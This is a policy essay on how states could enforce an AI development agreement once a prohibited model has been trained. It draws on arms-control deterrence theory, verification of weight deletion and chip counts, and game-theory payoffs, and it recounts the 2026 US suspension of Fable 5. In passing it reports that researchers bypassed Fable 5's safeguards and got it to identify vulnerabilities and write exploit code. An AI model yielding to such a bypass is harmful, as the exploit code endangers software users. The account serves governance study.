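# Enforcing an AI Development Agreement After a Prohibited System Has Been Trained

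## What changes once a prohibited system exists

An AI development agreement is a commitment among states to keep AI systems below an agreed level of power, usually until researchers know how to build stronger ones safely. Proposals for such agreements borrow heavily from arms control and mostly detail how to prevent violations by counting the specialised chips that AI needs, inspecting the data centres that house them, and noticing forbidden projects early enough to stop them. If prevention fails and a developer finishes a prohibited system, meaning a model whose training or abilities exceed what the agreement allows, the parties that kept their word (the compliant parties) must decide how to respond. They can try to eliminate the system, punish the violator, resume their own development, or accept the system under certain conditions.

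### Training, weights and the two kinds of limit

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. In training, chips process a huge body of data and repeatedly adjust a long list of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. Current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's technical governance team wants a long halt to work on AI that far exceeds human ability. When training ends, a file holds the weights. Using them to compute answers to questions is called inference. A frontier training run takes thousands of chips, but running one copy of the finished model takes a small fraction of that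 number. Anyone with the file, suitable chips and the right software can run the model.

The more common kind of limit caps the computing power used in training, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. They estimate that some existing models exceeded this ceiling, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 taking about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, but their draft would let people keep using existing models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also treats a cap on training compute as the standard case.

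Computing power is convenient to limit because the chips are expensive, specialised and countable. But it is only a proxy for what a system can do, and the relationship between the two changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, matching a model trained at today's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, barely enough to require monitoring. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better training methods.

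The other kind of limit applies to abilities that testers can measure, such as whether a system can carry out AI research largely on its own. This kind tracks the danger more closely, but it requires a system to test. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap can in principle catch a training run halfway through, while violations of an ability limit tend to come to light only once the system, or an advanced version of it, has been built. Scher and colleagues add that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear. An agreement that limits abilities therefore needs a plan for finished systems from the start.

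### Agreements at the end of 2026

No binding international agreement sets either limit. In the United States, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The signers state that they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. A former government negotiator complains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that this wording is not legally binding. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

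Washington and Beijing agreed in September to a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents and a dialogue on AI that was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined exchanges on evaluating advanced models before release and on preserving human control, but he did not say whether the channel was operating (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed, at their meeting in Shenzhen that month, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, VOA reported, and Trump said on the same trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

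All of this is closer to mutual warning than to limitation. An article in War on the Rocks calls warning a weaker bargain than a "capability cap", since it makes surprises less damaging but lets both sides keep building. Even mutual warning would require preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share.

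### State A, State B and the question after detection

Suppose an agreement with MIRI's compute limit is in force and both State A and State B have joined it. State A learns, perhaps from a whistleblower, that a developer in State B has finished a system trained with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit. State A does not know whether State B's government ordered the project, tolerated it or missed it. It also does not know how many copies of the weights exist, and it cannot be sure how long its response window is, meaning the time in which it can still act before State B's advantage is secure. Finke settles on four months as the notice a state should give before openly leaving such an agreement, roughly the time taken by the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, but a secret violator gives no notice.

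The classic treatment of State A's position is *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), which Fred Charles Iklé wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, during negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Arms-control debate at the time focused on how to detect cheating. Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the risk of detection may deter nobody by itself. A government tempted to cheat holds back only if it expects the consequences of being caught to outweigh the gain. In a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he warned that a violator might hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

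Iklé considered four kinds of consequence. The first was world opinion, from which he expected little; *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his explanation that "memory is so short". The second was the political reaction of the injured country, which could include sanctions. Iklé doubted that the country would sustain this reaction, because it might have longer-term policies towards the violator that it did not want to spoil over a breach that was already complete. The third was military measures to restore the situation that would have existed if nobody had signed an agreement. In the fourth, the injured country would go beyond restoration. It would treat the breach as evidence of hostile intent, give up negotiated restraint and arm itself more heavily than before, so the violator might end up worse off than if it had never cheated.

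Iklé thought restoration was a poor deterrent. Let G be what a violator gains if nobody notices, and p the chance that somebody does. If detection leads only to restoration, a caught violator gains nothing. Its expected gain from cheating, ignoring the cost of the attempt, is (1 − p)G, which is never below zero, whatever the detection rate. Iklé described the cheat's view of this bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If punishment instead leaves a caught violator worse off by L, the expected gain becomes (1 − p)G − pL, which is negative once pL exceeds (1 − p)G. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, an L of just over a ninth of G is enough. It is hard to make the violator believe the threat of punishment, because punishment also harms the side that imposes it, through a larger defence budget and the risk of a faster arms race.

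Roberts notes that Iklé wrote almost entirely about the test ban, which differs from an AI agreement in an important way. A country that catches another testing warheads can test its own. If State B has trained a prohibited system, State A can resume training, but until its own system is ready, State B can use a stronger one, possibly to speed up its next round of research. Restoration may therefore leave State A behind, so cheating looks like a better bet than Iklé supposed. How much better depends on the system. A model slightly over the limit would give State B little advantage, but one that could automate much of AI research might give it a lead that keeps growing.

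Iklé's low opinion of reputation is a problem for current proposals. Finke mentions schemes in which the signatories would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could halt it from outside, but plans for the case where they cannot. The great powers would then comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation, which is close to the consequence in which Iklé had least faith. Finke adds that reputation matters more where states expect to keep gaining from trade with one another, and that powerful AI makes those gains uncertain.

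Iklé also expected sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones. If he was right, the governments that sanctions frighten most will mostly have stayed within the limit, so a government that has finished a prohibited system is more likely than average to be one that State A cannot move with sanctions. The exception, which may be common, is when a developer broke the limit without its government's knowledge. That government might be quite cautious and easy to persuade.

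The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk comes close to a pure test of Iklé's main claim. The radar broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. When the two superpowers signed the treaty, such a violation seemed very unlikely because detection was almost certain. The Soviet government built the radar anyway and assumed that the American response would be tolerable, according to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018). The study also covers violations by Germany after the First World War, Iraq and North Korea. It found that fear of detection and response had some effect in the German and Iraqi cases but did not prevent any of the four violations. Koch, Scheber and Guthe acknowledge that they picked cases in which somebody had cheated, so their study cannot show how often the prospect of consequences deters violations.

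### From deterrence to compellence

Iklé's question concerned deterrence, a threat meant to prevent an act. Once State B's system exists, deterrence has failed, and State A needs something else if it wants the system gone. Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, is a threat or penalty meant to make a party stop or reverse what it has already done. For each case, Koch and colleagues ask why deterrence failed and, separately, why efforts to restore compliance succeeded or failed.

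Compellence usually takes more pressure, and some invented numbers show one reason. Say that a working system would be worth 100 to State B, that training it costs 20, and that the run has a 60 per cent chance of success. Before training, State B can expect a net gain of 40, so a certain penalty of 50 is enough to put it off. After a successful run the 20 is spent and the doubt has gone. State B now compares a system worth 100 with a penalty of 50, and keeps the system. Any penalty between 40 and 100 would have deterred State B and will fail to compel it. (If the run disappoints, State B can give up the result cheaply, but then State A had little to fear from it.)

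State A can leave a deterrent threat in place for years, and the threat succeeds for as long as State B does not build the system. Once the system exists, a demand to give it up needs a deadline, because delay lets State B keep using the system and copying the weights while diplomats talk. Complying is also more humiliating than being deterred, because a government that dismantles a finished system under threat does so publicly and cannot claim that it never meant to build one.

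The four historical cases give little reason to expect quick enforcement. Koch and colleagues count only one violation that ended peacefully, the Krasnoyarsk radar. The United States pressed its demand there for more than six years and may have needed Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival in power to succeed. War settled the Iraqi case, and the other two remained unresolved throughout the periods they studied. The radar could still be dismantled after six years, but a lead in AI might be secure long before then, so the method that eventually worked on Krasnoyarsk could come too late for State A.

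State A may still be able to deter State B from training a larger successor, giving the weights to others or using the system in an attack. Its handling of State B will also influence any third country considering a similar violation. State A might achieve these smaller aims even if it fails to remove the system.

### The limits of a training ban

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is among the most detailed agreements proposed, but it addresses the stage before a prohibited system exists. "We need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained," they write. If a trained system could cause catastrophic harm through inference, or could do much of the work of AI development itself, governments would have to control inference as well as training. The framework concentrates on preventing training, and Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference "would require more invasive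 measures". They also list responses to a country found working towards superintelligence, escalating from diplomacy and economic sanctions to unspecified means of disrupting the work, but these aim to halt development.

Under the draft, inspectors begin by checking whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, and running existing ones is normally allowed. In State B, running the model is the danger, so inspectors would need to know which model each set of chips was running, which is much more intrusive for a company or an army. The draft also lets people keep small clusters outside monitored facilities, up to the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s are far too few for frontier training, but they have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about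 1,000. An unmonitored cluster that the draft allows could therefore hold and run a complete copy of a very large prohibited system, though only for a modest number of tasks at a time. To rule that out, State A would need access to chips that the agreement never required anyone to declare.

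## What can still be undone after training

State A has five ways to take away the advantage State B gained from its prohibited system. It can demand that State B delete the weights, lock them away under inspection, stop or limit inference, give up the chips needed to run the model at scale, or keep the model out of further AI research. Suppose for now that State B agrees to cooperate, perhaps because its government never wanted the system. State A must still judge whether State B has done what it agreed to do, and inspectors can confirm far more about some of these remedies than about others.

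### Deleting the weights

Nobody can run a model without its weights, so deleting them looks like a complete remedy. Inspectors would first want evidence that the weights file holds the prohibited system and not a weaker decoy. They could run the model on test questions. They could also compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the file (a short string that changes if any part of the file changes) and look for the same string in the developer's storage records. Inspectors can then watch technicians wipe or shred the drives. They should also ask for the checkpoints, the intermediate versions of the weights that developers save during training in case a run crashes, because the last checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model.

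The problem is that files are easy to copy. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit line, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, carries 10 billion bits a second, so the transfer takes 800 seconds, or about 14 minutes with network overhead. If State A hears about the system four weeks after training ended, that line could already have carried about 2,900 copies. Copying leaves the original unchanged, and a terabyte also fits on a drive that an engineer can carry out in a pocket.

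State B can show that it has destroyed one copy by destroying it in front of a witness, but to show that no copy remains, it would have to account for every place where one could be, including private homes and computers abroad. An encrypted copy looks like random data to anyone without the key. If an employee took the file, State B's government may not know whether a copy remains.

Searching for hidden copies of the system helps only partly. Suppose State A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that State B hid a single copy, and State A's inspectors run a search with an 80 per cent chance of finding it if it exists. If they find nothing, the chance that a copy exists falls to about 17 per cent. If State B hid five copies in unconnected places, the same search would almost certainly find at least one, exposing the deceit, but would have only about a 33 per cent chance of finding all five.

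Deletion also leaves the training method intact. State B's researchers still know how they designed the model, which data they used and in what order, and which experiments failed. A second attempt can skip the failures, so it should cost less than the first. The model's answers may survive too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes distillation, in which a developer asks one model a huge number of questions and trains another on the replies. State B could have stored such replies before it deleted anything.

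Deletion therefore delays State B. If the compute needed for training keeps falling threefold a year, State B could reproduce its system within the ceiling in MIRI's draft in a little over two years. Inspectors would still have to approve the run, but the people who built the system are probably the best placed to find a way to train it with less compute.

### Custody and limits on inference

State B might give up the weights more readily if it did not have to destroy them. Technicians could encrypt the weights, store them in a sealed vault and split the key between the two states so that neither could decrypt them alone. Researchers might study the model later, or the parties might release it once they knew how to make it safe.

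Arms-control inspectors already use remote monitoring. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015 in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, keeps cameras and seals at declared nuclear sites. With similar equipment, inspectors could confirm that nobody had opened the vault and that the file's fingerprint had not changed. They would know no more about copies made earlier than if the file had been deleted.

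Custody also depends on State B continuing to admit the inspectors. Russia halted American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). If State B did the same, only the missing half of the key would keep it from running the model immediately.

Alternatively, inspectors could leave the weights where they are and control what the chips do with them. Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and would later rely on tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips, which engineers have yet to develop. To enforce a ban on one model, inspectors could rerun a sample of logged requests on a permitted model and check that the answers match. If the weights have not already been copied elsewhere, it would also be worth restricting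 the data centre's outgoing line. A line limited to 10 megabits a second could still carry text to several thousand users at once, but the 14-minute transfer would take more than nine days.

A complete ban would waste whatever is useful about the system, so the parties might instead limit the number of requests or their purpose. Inspectors can meter the number, but purpose is harder to judge. The comparison with arms control is weaker here because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than check whether a substance is present. They also couldn't enforce either limit on copies running on undeclared chips.

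### Removing chips and barring research use

Chips are the easiest of these things to inspect. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints and officials can track inventories by serial number. Advanced chips meet both conditions, unlike software, which meets neither. Inspectors could watch State B remove chips from its data centres and match the serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records. They would still be unsure how many smuggled chips State B has and how much computing power it rents abroad.

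State B could still run the model after losing most of its chips, since 16 H100s have enough memory for one copy of a trillion-weight model. But cutting its H100s from 100,000 to 1,000 would reduce the number of copies it could run at once from more than 6,000 to about 60. If the system is dangerous mainly because it can do AI research in bulk, this reduction may be worth more than deleting the model, because State A could verify the reduction but not the deletion.

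The United States has begun to restrict rented chips. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in force since November 19, 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, since the operator of a foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts to provide such access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which have enough memory for nearly 50 copies of a trillion-weight model. Enforcement depends heavily on data centres knowing who their customers are and who owns those customers.

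A ban on using the model for AI research would address the worry that State B's lead will keep growing, but it is the hardest remedy to check. A request to fix code can look much the same whether the code sorts invoices or trains a model. Inspectors could confirm that a laboratory's computers have no connection to the prohibited system, but they could not tell whether an engineer had consulted it elsewhere and brought an idea back to the laboratory.

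For this reason, Scher and colleagues would enforce their limits on research partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Relying on people has some precedent. Wasil and colleagues recount how defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which had gone undetected under the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without inspections. But State A cannot count on a defector coming forward within the response window. It may also struggle to hire inspectors who understand what they are looking at. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

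### South Africa's weapons and the records for AI

South Africa is the most encouraging precedent for verifying that a state has given up a finished weapon. It secretly built six nuclear bombs and started a seventh, then took them apart and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme only in March 1993, after officials had also destroyed many of the design documents.

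IAEA inspectors therefore had to confirm the absence of weapons they had never seen. They did this largely by reconstructing how much highly enriched uranium the country had ever produced. Bombs need the isotope uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. An enrichment plant concentrates uranium-235 but does not create any, so all of it that enters the plant must leave in the product or the waste, or stay in the equipment. Inspectors compared the plant's operating records with the material they could measure, and they spoke to people who had worked on the programme. Early calculations left a discrepancy, but after more work on the records, the agency concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced.

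Chip logs are the nearest equivalent for AI. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy 10,000 H100s for about four weeks if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Inspectors could add up the hours that State B's declared chips had worked, subtract the uses that State B could document, and see whether enough time was left for a second prohibited run. Training records would help inspectors check those documents. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers keep regular snapshots of the weights, along with the data used between them, so that an inspector can repeat a short stretch of training and check that it leads from one snapshot to the next. Interviewing staff separately could expose a false account that the logs had not revealed.

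State A could learn a good deal from these records about how many prohibited systems State B had trained, but very little about how many copies exist, because copying a file uses almost no computing power. If South Africa had hidden enough uranium for a bomb, that amount would have been missing from its accounts, whereas State B's accounts will still balance if it hides a copy of the weights. Network logs would help, since a terabyte leaving a data centre is conspicuous, but only if they cover every line and nobody has edited them. Even then, they would not record a copy carried out on a portable drive.

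Recent work on inspection mostly concerns finding forbidden activity. Andersson Sundén and colleagues (2026) propose continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, backed by site visits. Anomalies in computing use would trigger some inspections automatically, because states have tended not to demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. Such a system would give State A much of what it needs for a chip ledger. The researchers expect AI abilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so the system would need frequent revision. It also offers no way to count copies.

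South Africa also wanted outsiders to believe that it had disarmed. Its government had decided to disarm for its own reasons and gave inspectors unusually wide access. If State B gives up its system only under pressure, it has less reason to help State A find every copy.

### Legal orders against finished models

National regulators already order companies to delete models. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, to delete the data and the algorithms derived from it. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models trained on customers' photos. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected unlawfully from children. Settlements in 2023 with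 Ring, which sells home cameras, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid included similar terms.

The FTC mainly relies on the company to confirm the deletion. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and confirm in writing that it had done so. That may be enough for a company that faces court penalties if it lies and whose model is worth little outside one product. A government with a strategically valuable system has much more reason to lie, and there is no court above it to impose penalties. The FTC's cases also concerned the misuse of personal data, so a surviving copy would have violated people's privacy but not threatened another country.

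Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can evaluate the model first, and it can accept binding commitments from the provider instead. Its enforcement powers, which include fines, took effect in August 2026. The Act defines withdrawal and recall in terms of supply and use, so in practice the Commission can limit inference in the EU, but a provider could comply while keeping the weights and serving customers elsewhere.

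### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government caused one of the world's most advanced models to go offline within hours. It acted under US export law, not a treaty. The company was in the United States and had not exceeded any internationally agreed limit.

On June 9, the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it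 disabled both models for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the shutdown that night.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that he did not think the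 law required them to.

Commerce cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because they pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce applied the requirement to foreign nationals of every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

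It is doubtful that either ground covers access to a model. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights. Commerce could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer, but the Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak. Under the regulations, giving a foreign national in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Legion, a legal-technology company with Canadian developers, sued on June 23. It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the lawsuit did not settle the question.

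Access returned in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30, after 18 days, he ended the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again from July 1. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick confirmed the change publicly.

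In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to meet these commitments or if circumstances change (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

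The episode gives State A good reason to seek a suspension of inference first. Anthropic stopped serving the models the same evening, well before anyone had settled how dangerous they were. The order concerned access and did not require Anthropic to delete the weights, so the company could restore Fable 5 the day after the controls ended. State B could suspend its system just as fast while inspectors worked on the slower remedies, and it would lose nothing permanently if the accusation proved wrong.

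But the method depended on Anthropic controlling the weights and being willing to obey the law. If the company had published the weights, the same letter could not have recalled the downloaded copies. State A's officials also have no legal authority over a developer in State B, so they would have to persuade State B's government to issue the order. They would then have to find out whether the developer was still running the model in private.

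Even the American government's authority over weights is less settled than the episode suggests. A January 2025 regulation required an export licence for the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the BIS rule of November 2026 formally removed that requirement while tightening the controls on chips.

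## When a threat to punish is believable

Every remedy described so far depends on State B's cooperation. If State B refuses, State A has to rely on threats, but punishment, as Iklé saw, also harms the side that imposes it. A government could make a threat sincerely and later have good reason not to carry it out, because the punishment would hurt its own country and might still leave State B with the system. If State B expects this, the threat will not deter it.

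### Gan's agreement game

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies this problem. Gan imagines two rival countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to pause frontier AI development. Each can keep to the pause or secretly continue development.

The payoffs rest on the same assumptions for both countries. Survival is worth 1, and full strategic control is worth another 4. If both pause or both develop AI, each expects half of that control. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

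| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These numbers are illustrative. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values for survival and control, so only the reasoning applies to a real agreement.

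Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, regardless of what the other does. Advancing yields a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other country pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if it advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would have preferred the 2.5 from a mutual pause.

If monitoring exposes the follower's project in time, the leader can restart its own development, which leads to a race worth 1.0 to it, or keep waiting, which is worth 0.6. Restarting recovers the leader's half-share of control. That share is worth 2 and the leader has a 60 per cent chance of surviving the race, so the gain is 1.2. Against this, the leader spends 0.6 more on development, and its risk of not surviving rises by 20 percentage points. Since survival is worth 1, the added risk loses it another 0.2, for a total loss of 0.8. The leader would restart, and the follower should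 believe the threat, because the leader is better off carrying it out than doing nothing.

This threat requires little monitoring. A follower that cheats gets 1.0 if the leader catches it in time and 3.2 if not, so at a detection rate of about 32 per cent, the expected payoff from cheating equals the 2.5 from complying. That rate removes the incentive to cheat, but a follower that tries anyway still has a 68 per cent chance of success.

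### A window that shrinks during the pause

Detection helps only if it leaves the leader enough time to respond. In Gan's model, the response window is the time until the follower's secret project passes the leader's frozen level of ability, minus any time the leader needs to restart. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause because a follower that has been learning from the leader's advances slows down as it closes the gap.

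The gap stays the same while both countries comply, but the window shrinks. Gan assumes that each country's stock of chips keeps growing and that its computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later has more chips, so it catches up sooner. The window falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two years.

The countries have to spend more on monitoring to catch cheats within a shorter window. Each gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the monitoring price Gan assumes, the spending needed reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months. By month 24, enough monitoring would cost 1.8 and leave each country with 0.7, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing, so both would rather race.

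The date depends considerably on the inputs. If the leader takes two months to restart, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Halving the price of monitoring instead extends it to month 31.8. If the follower matches the leader's computing power but is still six months behind, the window starts at 4.4 months and the agreement never takes effect at the original monitoring price. An agreement between near equals is therefore the hardest to enforce by threatening to restart.

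Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive, which may be too pessimistic about the leader's prospects. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a planned 36-month pause, the follower overtakes the leader during the pause. But after restarting, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The window matters as much as Gan supposes only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, perhaps because the follower can use it to attack.

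### Adding a penalty after the breakout

Gan's game ends once a breakout succeeds. The violator receives 3.2 and the other country has no further move, so the game omits State A's decision about whether to punish State B after State B has finished its system. A simple extension, not part of Gan's analysis, adds this decision.

Let p be the chance that State A catches a breach in time. If it does not, State B expects to suffer a later penalty of size L with probability q. State B will comply if

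2.5 ≥ p(1.0) + (1 − p)(3.2 − qL).

With p at 0.2, the right-hand side is 2.76 − 0.8qL, so qL must be at least 0.325. If State B thinks the penalty is 50% likely, L must be at least 0.65, about a fifth of what the breakout is worth. If State B thinks it is only 10% likely, L must be at least 3.25, more than the breakout is worth.

| Chance of catching the breach in time | Expected late penalty needed (qL) | Size of penalty if State B thinks it 50 per cent likely |
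|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 10 per cent | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| 20 per cent | 0.325 | 0.65 |
| 30 per cent | 0.06 | 0.11 |

A believable late penalty can also make up for a shrinking window. An expected penalty of 0.325 reduces the value of a breakout from 3.2 to 2.875. With Gan's other assumptions unchanged, the shortest workable window falls from 6.89 months to about four, and the agreement would still hold at month 24.

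State B will estimate q by working out what State A would gain from punishing. After a successful breakout, State A is left with 0.6. If a penalty hurts State B without changing what it does, State A gains nothing, so even a small loss from imposing it is a reason to hold off. If the penalty has a one in four chance of restoring an even race, State A gains 0.1 on average and should accept a loss of no more than that. If it has the same chance of getting State B to abandon the system and return to the pause, State A could sensibly accept a loss of up to 0.475.

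Once State B has trained a prohibited system, some threatened penalties are much more believable than others. State A has a direct reason to cut off the chips that State B needs to run the system, because that reduces the danger. A threat to impose a general trade embargo, which would hurt both countries and leave the system running, is harder to believe unless State A cares a lot about impressing other governments or keeping a reputation for carrying out its threats.

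The system's abilities also affect whether State A's threat is believable. If State B's model is only slightly better than the agreement allows, State A may decide that a confrontation is not worth it. If the model is very capable, State B might use it to attack State A's networks or find substitutes for lost imports. Punishment would then be riskier for State A and less effective, so the threat could be weakest against the most serious breaches.

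### Which limits invite a challenge

A red line is a limit that a government threatens to punish others for crossing. Research on nuclear proliferation identifies four weaknesses that let a determined state get past a red line without provoking the full response. The line may be arbitrary, with no obvious difference between its two sides, or so imprecise that governments can argue about whether anyone crossed it. Outsiders may be unable to verify that a state crossed it. The line may also be incomplete, leaving the state another route to the same result.

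States have exploited all of these. Israel promised in the 1960s not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and its ambassador suggested to American officials in 1968 that an untested and unannounced weapon would not count as introduced. India called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful explosion. Syria hid a reactor inside an unremarkable building.

After 2019, Iran moved more gradually, raising its enrichment of uranium in steps from under 4 per cent to 60 per cent. Weapons usually use about 90 per cent. Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, estimated that Iran might by then need only a month to make enough material for a bomb. Building a weapon that fits on a missile would probably take another year or two, but inspectors do not track that work, so it would be harder to detect and stop. American presidents had long said that "all options were on the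 table" without specifying what would trigger force. Brewer and Miller argued that Iran's progress had made this vagueness too risky. If the United States waited for a finished weapon, it might act too late, but each earlier step seemed a minor reason to use force.

Compute limits have a similar weakness. The limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft is precise, but nothing special happens to a model at that point. State B could train a model with 10 per cent more compute and ask whether State A wants to wreck relations over so little. Twenty-five successive increases of that size would take State B past ten times the limit. State B could also exceed the limit that far in one step by using undeclared chips.

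A compute limit is also incomplete. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that developers can raise a model's abilities after training by running it for longer on each problem. Training methods may also improve much faster than threefold a year. The paper cites estimates of up to 60-fold, and at that rate State B could replace its system with an equally capable one, without exceeding the limit, after about seven months. State A would then have no breach to punish, even though the replacement would be just as dangerous.

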